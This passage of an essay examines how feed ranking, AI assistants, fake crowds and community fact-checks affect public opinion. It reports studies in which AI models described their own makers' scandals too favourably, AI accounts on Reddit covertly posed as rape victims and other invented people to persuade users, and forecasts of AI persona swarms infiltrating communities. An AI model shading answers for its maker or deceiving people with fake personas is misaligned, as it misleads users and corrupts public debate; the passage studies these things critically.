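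These samples were big enough to detect quite small effects, so the results are strong evidence against the claim that Facebook's ranking was rapidly turning Americans against one another. They are weaker evidence that ranking is harmless, because the original researchers compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that was cleaner than usual. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had introduced emergency changes around the election, which cut the share of untrustworthy news in people's feeds by about a quarter.

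The participants had also used ranked feeds for years. Germain Gauthier and colleagues could also study the change from a chronological feed to a ranked one, because some X users had chosen the chronological feed. In 2023 they randomly assigned about 5,000 active American users to one feed or the other for seven weeks (*Nature*, 2026). People who switched to the ranked feed became more conservative on several questions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, such as inflation and immigration, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. They were also 7.4 points less likely to have a favourable view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

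Switching from the ranked to the chronological feed had no comparable effect, and Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason. The ranked feed showed more posts from conservative activists and fewer from traditional news organisations, and users who tried it began to follow some of those activists. They kept following them after the ranking was turned off, so the activists' posts still appeared in their chronological feeds.

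This would explain why the Meta experiments found so little. If a ranking affects people mainly when they first encounter it, researchers who switch it off years later will find no effect and may wrongly conclude that it never had one. This explanation is uncertain because X in 2023 and Facebook in 2020 were different platforms with different users. Even on X, neither change had a significant effect on which party people supported or how warmly they felt about each side.

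Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (*Science*, 2025) tested the effect of changing the position of only one kind of post in a feed. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension in which a language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The extension moved these posts down for some users and up for others. People who saw fewer of them ended up about 2.1 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale than a comparison group, and people who saw more ended up about 2.5 points colder. The researchers estimate that a change of this size in Americans' feelings had previously taken about three years.

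A chronological feed changes many things at once, and their effects may cancel out. On Facebook, it reduced uncivil content but increased political content and content from untrustworthy sources. Piccardi and colleagues made a narrower change, so cancelling effects are less likely, and they did not need Meta's or X's cooperation. However, users knew they had installed an extension, and nobody measured whether the effect lasted for months.

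The experiments suggest that feeds greatly change what people see, and change by a few points how they feel and which issues they think matter. There is little sign that feeds change which party people support. The studies disagree less than they seem to, because those that found effects found small ones, and most of those that found none tested removing a feed. X has replaced the system that Milli, Gauthier and their colleagues studied, so their exact figures may no longer apply.

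None of these experiments can show what happens when politicians and publishers adapt to a ranking, because they changed only the participants' feeds, and the people writing the posts were still writing for everyone else. A former Facebook executive whom Stucke quotes thinks the platform rewards outsider candidates for posting inflammatory material. If so, even someone with a chronological feed reads a debate that the ranking has shaped.

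### One answer in place of ten links

A search page lists several sources, so a reader who distrusts one can click on another. But an AI assistant usually writes one answer, and Stucke argues that this gives a new kind of power to whoever supplies the assistant with information.

1. A language model knows only what was in its training data, so to answer questions about recent events it needs "grounding", which means looking up current pages through a search engine.
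2. Good grounding needs a good search engine, and Google has had about 90 per cent of the market outside China for over a decade. It collects as many queries and clicks in 13 months as Microsoft would in 17.5 years, and it uses them to improve its results.
3. Google typically passes only the first ten results to the assistant.
4. If Google ranks a source on its second page, the answer will therefore leave that source out, and users will not find it unless they already know where to look.

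Stucke saw the effect of poor grounding in October 2025, when he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini to assess a post he had written that mentioned the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. ChatGPT and Claude treated the killing as an error, and only Gemini had information about it. A user who trusted ChatGPT or Claude would have rejected a true statement.

The argument about gatekeepers is stronger than the claim that there will be only one. OpenAI built its own search index after problems with outside suppliers, and Microsoft and Brave run others. Stucke's test used a single post and three assistants. An assistant that searches can avoid that mistake, though its user may not know whether it has searched.

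Assistants may even widen what some people see. Stucke cites the European Commission's finding that most people click only on the top search results, so a typical reader used to see the views of only one or two pages. An assistant that reads ten pages may report a disagreement this reader would have missed. Unlike a newspaper, it can also argue the opposing case on request. The benefit depends largely on whether the answer mentions that sources disagree, because people rarely ask for the other side of a dispute they haven't heard of.

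Assistants could also reduce the supply of reporting. Publishers let Google copy their pages because search sent them readers, but readers who get an answer at the top of the search results have less reason to visit. Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, blames Google's AI summaries for a fall of more than a third in visits to its websites since 2024. Stucke reports that a publisher can keep its articles out of those summaries only by leaving Google's search results altogether, which few can afford. He wants new laws so that publishers don't have to make this choice. Google says the summaries lead people to search more and discover more content. Competitive markets already produce too little good reporting, and an assistant that gives away the substance of that reporting further reduces the reward for producing it.

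### Assistants that play down their makers' controversies

An assistant that describes something slightly too favorably is harder to catch than a search engine that buries a page, since anyone can look at the second page of results. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether AI models describe the companies that made them too favorably. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 models from those companies to discuss them, using 25 different prompts, such as asking for a summary or asking whether the story was a reason to boycott the company.

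Other AI models then scored each answer from 1 to 5 for its language, content and completeness. Finke and Casper adjusted the scores for how favourable each model's answers were overall, how bad each story was, and differences between prompts and between judges. They then measured any extra favour in a model's answers about its own maker on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 would mean that the answers were always as favourable as possible to the maker and as unfavourable as possible to everyone else.

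| Company | Extra favour to itself |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek | 0.08 |
| Anthropic | 0.05 |
| OpenAI | 0.04 |
| Alibaba, Meta and Google | No clear effect |

The bias is about 0.6 points on the five-point scale for xAI and about 0.14 for OpenAI, so it is easier to find across thousands of answers than in one conversation. One story concerned xAI's Grok, which had consulted Elon Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and Gaza. Asked how a user should respond to the story, Grok advised no change and counted xAI's quick fix in the company's favour. Anthropic's models seemed to doubt that the article was real in 22 per cent of their answers about Anthropic and 9 per cent of those about other companies.

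Finke and Casper could not tell why this happens. A company might train its model to protect the company's reputation, either deliberately or by accident, perhaps by using documents its own staff wrote. A model might also have developed the tendency by itself. Finke and Casper checked whether the judges favoured their own makers and found no sign of it. The newest model was the least biased at each of the four companies, which could mean that the problem is shrinking or that newer models are better at recognising a test. Two Claude models sometimes told users to allow for the fact that Anthropic had made them, and no other model did this.

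A fact-checker might pass every sentence of such answers, as with the water company's chatbot, but competition offers a fairly good defence because the assistants' biases differ. A user who doubts Grok's account of an xAI scandal can ask Gemini, and such biases cancel out when the advisers' goals meet Collina and colleagues' condition. Finke and Casper suggest that journalists use systems from more than one company. However, people have to suspect a bias before they look for a second opinion, and an assistant's answer about its maker looks like its answers about anything else.

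Comparing assistants does not help against a bias that all the companies share, and Finke and Casper's method cannot detect such a bias. If every model were equally gentle about AI companies in general, the method's adjustment for how kindly models treat everyone would remove that bias from the results.

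## Fake crowds and coordinated accounts

Assistants that share a bias will agree with one another, and people usually take agreement as a sign of truth. They are often right to, but agreement is good evidence only if the sources reached their views independently. Astroturfing makes a campaign run by a few people look like independent support from many, for example by using several accounts to post the same opinion.

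### Why a count of opinions is evidence

Suppose a resident hears a claim about the water sale that she cannot check. She thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it is true, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that real people who look into such claims endorse 60 per cent of the true ones and 40 per cent of the false ones. An endorsement is then 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true, so by Bayes' rule each independent endorsement multiplies her odds by 1.5. One endorsement raises her estimate from 20 to 27 per cent. Five multiply her odds by about 7.6 and raise her estimate to 65 per cent, although none of the five people is an expert and she has heard no arguments.

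If one person runs all five accounts, she has heard one opinion five times and should raise her confidence only to 27 per cent. Even that is generous, because it assumes the operator looked into the claim and might have rejected it. If the water company pays the operator to endorse whatever suits it, the endorsements give her no evidence about the claim and she should stay at 20 per cent.

A resident who knows about fake accounts can allow for them, but honest speakers then lose influence. Suppose she starts out thinking a claim has a 20 per cent chance of being true, and real people endorse true claims with probability 0.6 and false ones with probability 0.4. Suppose also that each account has an even chance of being fake, and fake accounts endorse everything. An account will then endorse a true claim with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.8, and a false one with probability 0.5 × 1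 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.7. Each endorsement multiplies her odds that the claim is true by 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14. Five endorsements raise her estimate to only 33 per cent, even if all five came from real people who had looked into the matter.

| Chance that an account is fake | Each endorsement multiplies the odds by | Endorsements needed to go from 20 to about 65 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.50 | 5 |
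| 10% | 1.39 | 6 |
| 50% | 1.14 | 15 |
| 90% | 1.02 | 96 |

The table treats each account as real or fake independently of the others. If the resident instead thinks there is a 50% chance that one paid operator runs all five, the five endorsements together multiply her odds by about 1.07, less than a single endorsement she trusts would.

In this example, a person's rejection of the claim still carries full weight because none of the fake accounts reject it. An operator can remove that advantage too by running fake accounts that reject the claim.

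### Twenty-two million comments

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission prepared to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million public comments. The New York attorney general's office later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*), and these came from three sources.

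- Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal.
- A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million comments against it.
- More than 1.6 million further comments against repeal came from a source that investigators could not identify. Many gave addresses outside the United States.

The industry's comments cost about 49 cents each. Its contractors copied names and addresses they already held and claimed these people had agreed to join the campaign. One contractor used details stolen in a data breach. Three of the contractors agreed to pay $4.4 million in fines. The attorney general's office found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud.

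According to internal documents, the campaign wanted to give the commission's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. An official who already favours a decision can point to the number of people who seem to support it, even if the arguments convince no one.

There were about 8.5 million fake comments on one side and 9.3 million on the other, but this near balance did not repair the damage. Only about 4 million comments were genuine, so an official who read ten at random could expect about two to be from real people. When both sides fake public support, the totals may be even and still be almost useless for judging public opinion.

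### Posts that change the subject

A fake crowd can also be useful without taking a side. Journalists and academics long believed that the Chinese government employed many commentators to argue with its critics online, known as the "50-cent party" because they supposedly earned 50 Chinese cents per post. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) tested this belief using leaked emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in Jiangxi province. The emails contained 43,757 posts that commentators had submitted as proof of their work.

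In a random sample of 200 of these posts, none argued with critics or taunted foreign countries. The researchers estimated that about 80 per cent of all the posts were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs, and that about 14 per cent offered praise or suggestions that hardly anyone would dispute. Government offices had produced more than 99 per cent of all the posts, and the researchers found no sign that anyone was paid per post. Many posts came in bursts, often when the authorities had reason to expect protests. Less than three hours after the office circulated news of riots in Shanshan, in the Xinjiang region, it reported that it had created hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development.

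King and his co-authors estimated that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million posts a year. They scaled up from Zhanggong district according to the number of internet users. Their calculation puts Jiangxi's internet users at about 20 million in one step and 14.7 million in the next, and using Zhanggong's rate per user throughout would give about 330 million posts. Either figure would mean that very roughly one Chinese social media post in 200 is fabricated, but both rest on one district's emails.

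King and colleagues infer that the posts are meant to distract people from events that might lead them to protest in the streets. They point out that changing the subject usually ends an argument more effectively than arguing back, but they could not measure whether the posts distracted readers. If the strategy works, it defeats counterspeech, because a critic gains nothing by rebutting a tribute to dead soldiers.

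### What forged comments do to readers

Operators evidently think fake crowds are worth paying for, but they could be wrong. Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2021), in *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, tested the effect on 2,353 people. According to EU vs Disinfo, a European Union project against pro-Kremlin disinformation whose material the researchers used, participants saw an invented Facebook preview of a news story from a reliable outlet. The stories were about the poisoning of the former Russian agent Sergei Skripal, the use of toxic gas in Syria, and interference in the 2016 US election. Below each preview were two forged comments, apparently from ordinary users, doubting that Russia, or its ally in the Syrian case, was responsible.

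The fake comments shifted participants' opinions and made them less certain. Zerback and Töpfl also found that a few such comments changed what readers believed the public thought, according to the University of Passau's *New article published*. The second result is better evidence that faking how many people hold a view affects readers, because the comments also gave reasons for doubt, and those arguments alone might have changed some opinions.

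Some participants received a warning before they read the comments. A general warning that someone would try to mislead them did not help, and neither did a warning that rebutted different arguments from the ones in the comments. Only a warning that rebutted the same arguments protected participants, and its effect was gone after two weeks. A campaign using this defence would have to know in advance what the fake accounts were going to say.

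### From copied text to AI personas

In the month the attorney general reported on the net neutrality comments, Farrell and Schneier argued in *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming* that the fakes were relatively crude, which is why investigators caught them. AI was already removing that weakness. Tech Policy Press' *Fake net neutrality comment campaign a harbinger of automated disinformation to come* describes how, in 2019, a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early language model, to file nearly 1,000 comments with Medicaid.gov, a US government health insurance site. Volunteers could not tell the comments from real ones.

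*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible next development. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep their identities and memories over time, pursue shared aims while varying their tone and content, adapt as people respond, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. Three of the paper's concerns match ways of making a fake endorsement more influential.

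1. Persistent identities make an account look real. A reader who sees two years of posts about gardening and the local football club will put the chance that the account is fake well below 50 per cent, so its endorsement multiplies her odds by something closer to 1.5 than to 1.14.
2. Coordination without copied text hides the common source. Anyone who sees the same sentence under five names will count it once. Five accounts that reach the same conclusion in different words, from different starting points, look like five opinions.
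3. Infiltration puts the endorsement where it carries most weight. Agents could map a social network, find a community and join it, and members would then hear the view from people who seemed to be their own.

Much of this is still a forecast, and Schroeder and colleagues call the harms they describe "conditional claims". They report that fabricated videos have already appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and that the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. The network's main audience seems to be the software that collects training text for language models, which would lead chatbots to repeat the forged consensus. The forecast is that swarms of thousands of personas could run millions of small tests, wear down a community's norms over the years or drive critics out of public life.

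In the best-documented operation of the older kind, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake Twitter accounts during the 2016 US election. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute some of the operation's limits to the cost and slowness of human work, which AI would reduce. But an operation that reaches almost nobody outside a small group will not reach more people just because its posts are cheaper to write. Much therefore depends on infiltration, which has the least evidence behind it.

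AI accounts may not be independent even when nobody coordinates them. In an experiment reported in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people and AI agents met in random pairs for 40 rounds to describe the same abstract shape, and saw their partner's description after each round. When a third of the participants were AI agents, the agents contributed 61 per cent of the words the group settled on. When three quarters were AI agents, the humans moved towards the agents' way of describing the shape. The agents listed triangles and squares, while human-led groups tended to see things like a sitting rabbit.

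The agents had no instructions to win. They all ran on the same model, so they started with similar descriptions and changed them less than people did. People at first resisted copying descriptions from partners they thought were AI, but adopted them as they became the norm. The shapes had no correct description, so the experiment concerns how groups settle on conventions. People may hold factual beliefs more firmly.

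### Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers joined these discussions with AI accounts without disclosing it.

For each post, AI models drafted 16 replies, another model picked a winner in a knockout tournament, and an account published it, typically after about 15 minutes. For some posts, a model first inferred the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier activity. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's preliminary write-up, reports that these personalised replies won a delta 18 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for replies without personal data, 9 per cent for replies from a model trained on past winners,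 and 3 per cent for human replies. No user publicly said they suspected that the accounts were AI.

The figures probably overstate how persuasive the AI was. The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only the 478 still on the site, and nobody knows whether the people who wrote the others were harder to persuade. The human figure includes careless replies, although the personalised AI did better than 98 per cent of the members who had already earned at least 30 deltas. A delta is easy to give, and the team did not check whether the change of mind lasted.

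*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments that the moderators had published, from 33 accounts. In 43 per cent, the AI claimed a personal identity or experience. The invented characters included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025).

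The comments were spread over 1,515 discussions, so two rarely appeared in the same one. The experiment therefore tested fake personal testimony more than fake crowds. Readers give extra weight to people who say they have lived through what is being discussed, and it is hard to challenge them without seeming to call a victim a liar.

Critics objected that the researchers had experimented on people without their consent and broken the forum's rule against AI comments. Sara Gilbert, who directs a Cornell University lab that studies online communities, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose without that trust. In the calculation, the drop in an endorsement's value from 1.5 to 1.14 reflects the same loss of trust.

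The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that members had asked for arguments against their views, and that a person had reviewed every comment for harm. But members had not asked for arguments that relied on made-up life stories. The moderators added that they often help researchers who ask first. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without deceiving members.

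The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but at first said the risks were minimal and did not justify suppressing the results. It later said the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical".

A later field experiment, with participants who had agreed to use a research chatbot, suggests that covert persuasion is harder than the Reddit figures imply. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), the chatbot quietly argued against some users' views on universal basic income for eight weeks, whenever it could raise the subject without arousing suspicion. Their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 that a single openly persuasive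 conversation achieved. A persuader who must avoid suspicion has to wait for an opening, but the Zurich accounts could choose discussions where someone had already raised the subject, and a swarm could do the same.

### Why a rebuttal leaves the count standing

Suppose five fake accounts posing as residents post that the water company kept its promises in the next town, and one links to a report. If a critic shows that the report is wrong, a reader can disregard it, but she still sees five apparent neighbours who trust the company, and she may assume that they have other reasons. None of the posts states that five independent people hold this view, so the critic has no explicit claim to correct.

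The critic can add only one dissenting opinion. Five independent people would have to reject the claim in public to bring the reader's confidence in it back from 65 to 20 per cent, and the operator can create five more accounts long before the critic finds those people. Replying to the fake posts may also push them up a ranked feed.

Identifying the accounts works better, since a reader who learns that one paid operator runs all five can go back to 20 per cent. But people are bad at guessing which accounts are fake. King and his co-authors examined posts by people whom other users had accused of belonging to the 50-cent party, and found that 65 per cent were argumentative or taunted foreign countries, which real 50-cent posts almost never did. The accused included a former chief economist of the World Bank and a comedian. People were looking for someone who argued for the government, so they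 suspected sincere nationalists and missed the real members, who were cheerleading.

Schroeder and colleagues warn that some operators may welcome exposure, because the confusion it causes can be as useful to them as a successful deception. Exposure also makes real people easier to dismiss as bots.

Answering a malicious swarm with a benevolent one, as supporters of open competition might suggest, faces two difficulties. Schroeder and colleagues object that honest groups cannot use deception or impersonation. The second difficulty, illustrated by the net neutrality comments, is that another fake crowd may even up the totals but makes the real opinions harder to find.

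### What the defences can do

Proof of personhood directly addresses forged counts by checking that each account belongs to a different living person, for example through an identity document or a face scan. With such a check, the Californian could have submitted only one comment instead of 7.7 million. The broadband campaign would have needed millions of willing participants, and paying 8.5 million of them a hypothetical $5 each would have cost ten times what it spent.

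Verifying that a real person holds each account does not stop people from posting on instructions. King and his co-authors concluded that humans wrote all of the Chinese government's posts, so all the writers would have passed the check. People can also rent out their verified accounts or paste in AI-written text. Schroeder and colleagues add that millions of internet users have no identity documents, that thieves can hijack verified accounts, and that dissidents and whistleblowers may depend on anonymity. They suggest letting verified people post anonymously. Cryptography makes this possible because users can prove that they have been verified without revealing who they are.

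Provenance tools record where a message came from, for instance through a verifiable signature from an organisation or device. They are the modern equivalent of the printer's name that Milton accepted. A signature can confirm that a statement comes from the council. But a missing signature proves little as long as most genuine posts are unsigned. A valid signature also does not show who paid the author or whether five signed authors are working together.

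Investigators detect coordinated networks by searching for accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be a coincidence. If two accounts each chose a random minute of the day to share a link, the chance that they would match three days in a row is about 1 in 3 billion. However, real people do not post at random, because they react to the same news at the same time, and genuine protests come in bursts.

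Even a good detector flags many real users as fake. Suppose 10,000 of a platform's million accounts are fake, and a detector catches 90 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the real accounts. It will flag 9,000 fake accounts and 9,900 real ones. A platform that deletes every flagged account would silence more real users than fake ones, so a flag is better used as a reason to investigate.

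AI personas can vary their wording and timing, but they must agree on the point they exist to promote, because the operator would gain nothing from personas that disagreed as often as real people do. Fifty accounts that all endorse a claim on which a town splits 60 to 40 are suspicious however differently they write, although a genuine supporters' club would look the same. Outside researchers can rarely look for such patterns without the platform's data. Schroeder and colleagues note that platforms have a reason not to look hard, because fake accounts inflate the activity figures their revenue depends on.

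An institution that needs to know how many people hold a view can avoid most of these problems by choosing whom to ask. If the council surveys 500 residents drawn at random from the electoral register, an operator with 1,000 invented residents gains nothing, because none of them is registered. The council can still read public comments for their arguments, since an argument's merit doesn't depend on who makes it. A resident scrolling through her feed can't sample people this way, so the safest opinions for her to count are those of people she knows offline.

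## Corrections and rebuttals after a falsehood has spread

A council can learn what residents believe from a random survey, but the survey doesn't correct false beliefs. Brandeis's remedy for those was more speech. Five things have to happen in order for a reply to repair the damage a falsehood has done.

1. Someone who can answer the falsehood notices it.
2. They publish a reply.
3. The reply reaches the people who saw the falsehood.
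4. Those people accept it.
5. They still accept it when they come to vote or act.

Multiplying the success rates of the five steps gives the share of misled people whose beliefs are corrected by replies. Suppose that critics notice 60 per cent of false posts about the water sale and answer half of those. Each reply reaches 20 per cent of the people who saw the post and convinces half of them, and 60 per cent of these are still convinced on voting day. The product is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.018, so replies correct the beliefs of 18 in every 1,000 misled people. If replies convinced every reader, the number would rise only to 36. Even if each step succeeded 80 per cent of the time, replies would help only about a third of those misled.

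The product is a rough guide because the steps affect one another. Critics are more likely to notice popular falsehoods, so replies may help more people than the product suggests. But replies may help fewer people if those who read corrections already doubted the falsehood.

### How a note gets onto a post

Community Notes lets X users attach corrections to misleading posts. It is the best place to measure the first three steps because X publishes the program's data. Eligible users write notes and other users rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful.

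Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the calculation. The software predicts the rating, from 0 to 1, that user u will give note n as

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ,

where μ is the average rating, iᵤ is how generous the rater usually is, and fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints that the software infers from past ratings. If a note pleases only one side, fᵤfₙ accounts for its good ratings. The remaining term, iₙ, measures how helpful people find the note whatever their side. X displays the note if iₙ is at least 0.40 and it meets some other conditions.

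The software also holds back notes with few ratings. It takes a note's average rating, adjusted for the raters' generosity and viewpoints, and multiplies it by roughly k/(k + 9), where k is the number of ratings. A note with an adjusted average of 0.8 therefore needs nine ratings to reach 0.40, and a note with an average of 0.5 needs 36. This guards against luck and against small groups that vote together, but many notes never receive enough ratings. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that had met every other main condition, and found that a third would have qualified if they had kept receiving ratings of the same quality. Among the older notes in this third, 69 per cent received no ratings from established raters after the first three days.

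### What notes achieve on X

X displays about one in ten proposed Community Notes. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, put the figure at 11.5 per cent of 1.8 million notes, and Laprevotte gives 9 per cent. According to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), 30 per cent of the notes displayed up to July 2024 later disappeared as their status changed.

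Estimates of how long Community Notes take to appear on X differ. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found an average of 65.7 hours after the post, while Laprevotte gives 26 hours. X may have become faster, and a few very late notes can greatly raise an average. Professional fact-checkers can be slower. Laprevotte cites a finding that during the 2022 US midterms the median fact-check came out four days after the false story first appeared.

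Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, estimated the effect of displaying a note. They tracked 40,078 posts from March to June 2023 for which someone had proposed a note, and X displayed notes on 6,757 of them. They compared each of these with a combination of posts without displayed notes that had spread in the same way until the note appeared. After that, the post gained 46 per cent fewer reposts, 44 per cent fewer likes and 13.5 per cent fewer views than the comparison. Over its whole life, it received only 11.6 per cent fewer reposts and 5.5 per cent fewer views, because so many people had seen it before the note appeared. The table shows how much the speed of the note mattered.

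| Time from post to note | Fewer reposts after the note | Fewer reposts over the post's life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Posts that attract quick notes may differ in other ways, so speed may not explain the whole pattern. The slowest notes may do some harm. Posts that got a note after 47 hours then gained 14 per cent more views and 27 per cent more replies than the comparison, perhaps because the note drew attention to an old post.

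Most false posts never get a Community Note. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found no note on 93.1 per cent of the X posts it identified as making false claims about the 2026 midterms. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, reports that Meta's notes on Instagram covered 3 per cent of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked.

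If notes worked as well in 2026 as in 2023, and posts with notes were as popular as other false posts, notes on 6.9 per cent of false posts would cut total reposts of false posts by 0.8 per cent (0.069 × 11.6). If each note had stopped every later repost, the cut would have been only about 1.7 per cent. If every false post had received a note as fast and convincing as today's, the cut would have been 11.6 per cent.

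This may explain two results that *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) calls curious. One team first estimated that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 61 per cent, and later found no effect on engagement with misinformation. Both results can be right if the first describes posts that received notes and the second describes misleading posts in general. An overall effect of about 1 per cent would be very hard to detect.

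Reducing reposts protects people who have not yet seen the falsehood but does not help those who have. In 2023 X began notifying people who had liked, reposted or replied to a post that later received a note. But the average noted post in Slaughter and colleagues' data had 2.7 million views and about 14,000 likes, or about one like per 200 views, so most of its viewers would not have been notified.

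Notes also do little to discourage the people who post falsehoods. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) finds that users keep their followers after a note corrects them. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) finds that users whose posts carried a displayed note went on posting misleading material about as often as users who wrote similar posts with notes that X never showed.

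### More notes and the same raters

AI has made Community Notes much easier to write, and X has accepted AI-written ones since July 2025. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers September 2025 to March 2026, found that X displayed 18.0 per cent of AI-written notes and 8.9 per cent of human-written ones. By May 2026, according to the publication Indicator, eight AI contributors were writing half of all visible notes.

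AI-written and human-written notes both waited a median of about six hours for a verdict, since both depend on human raters. Writing more notes does not help much if people lack the time to rate them. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, submissions grew by a factor of 1.59 while ratings per note fell by 35 per cent, so the total number of ratings hardly changed (1.59 × 0.65 ≈ 1.03).

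Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those behind several notes that X has already published. When he replayed 857,256 notes, this rule published 35,945 that X had not displayed. A representative sample of people rated them about as highly as the notes that only X's system had published. But the rule missed about a quarter of the notes X did display, and when both systems published a note, the rule was faster by a median of only 0.9 hours. Fake crowds can also distort any system that relies on ratings, as they do other counts of opinion. Laprevotte cites simulations in which 5 to 20 per cent of raters, acting together, could suppress helpful notes.

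DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, describes two further obstacles to correcting falsehoods. Her bot looked for evidence and drafted notes, which she approved before submitting. Many state and local government sites block automated visitors, so the bot often could not use an official announcement until a journalist had reported it. Rumours about very recent events were harder still to check, because there is no evidence to find until somebody investigates.

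The other obstacle is getting people on both sides to agree on a correction. During the 2026 mayoral election in Los Angeles, influencers claimed that officials were rigging the count against the candidate Spencer Pratt. DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* lists the evidence against the claim, including county records, the Associated Press's explanation of its own results feed, and the fact that a federal prosecutor had looked and found nothing. People and AI systems both wrote notes, but none won enough support from both sides for X to display it. Requiring that support makes a note more credible to people who distrust experts, but the requirement fails most often on partisan rumours, where such people most need correcting.

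DiResta also reports that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme. NewsGuard found that X's owner, Elon Musk, had promoted at least four false claims about the midterms, none of which carried a note. Only 6.9 per cent of false posts had notes, so four such posts would all lack one by chance about three times in four, and the missing notes do not show that the system protects him.

### Asking a chatbot in the thread

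Many X users now reply to a doubtful post by tagging a chatbot and asking whether it is true. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand (2025), in *@Grok is this true?*, counted about 1.7 million such requests in English to Grok and the search assistant Perplexity between February and September 2025. On 100 posts that professional fact-checkers had also examined, Grok's verdict matched theirs about 55 per cent of the time and Perplexity's about 58 per cent. These rates were not far below the 64 per cent at which the fact-checkers agreed with one another, though the sample was small. The two bots' verdicts flatly contradicted each other on about one post in seven. Later models may do better.

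A chatbot removes much of the delay because it can answer within minutes without raters. It can also confirm that a post is true, which Community Notes cannot do. According to *Fact-check?* (2026), X paused the display of notes that confirm a post in 2022, when raters often said that such posts needed no note, and has not resumed it. Some readers may treat a missing note as stronger evidence of accuracy than it is. If 93 per cent of false posts have no note, a reader who thinks a post is as likely to be false as true should lower the chance that it is false only to about 48 per cent.

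The bot answers only when somebody is suspicious enough to ask, and because its answer is a reply, X's feed will not show it to strangers. People are also likely to keep believing a wrong answer, since participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments followed a consistently wrong adviser as readily as a good one until they got feedback.

### Why a denial may not convince

Edward Glaeser and Cass Sunstein (2014), in *Does More Speech Correct Falsehoods?*, explained how two reasonable people can draw opposite conclusions from the same denial, which they called "asymmetric Bayesianism". Suppose a council denies a rumour that it secretly signed a water sale, and two residents had each thought there was a 40 per cent chance that the rumour was true. One trusts the council and thinks it is three times as likely to deny a false rumour as a true one, so her estimate falls to 18 per cent. The other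 thinks officials mostly deny what they want to hide, and that the council is three times as likely to deny a true rumour as a false one, so his estimate rises to 67 per cent.

Both residents apply Bayes' rule correctly, so better reasoning would not make them agree. They differ in how much they trust the source. A denial from someone the suspicious resident trusts, such as a campaigner against the sale who has inspected the contracts, could lower his estimate too. Glaeser and Sunstein also argued that a message can revive old memories and convictions, which may push people's beliefs in opposite directions.

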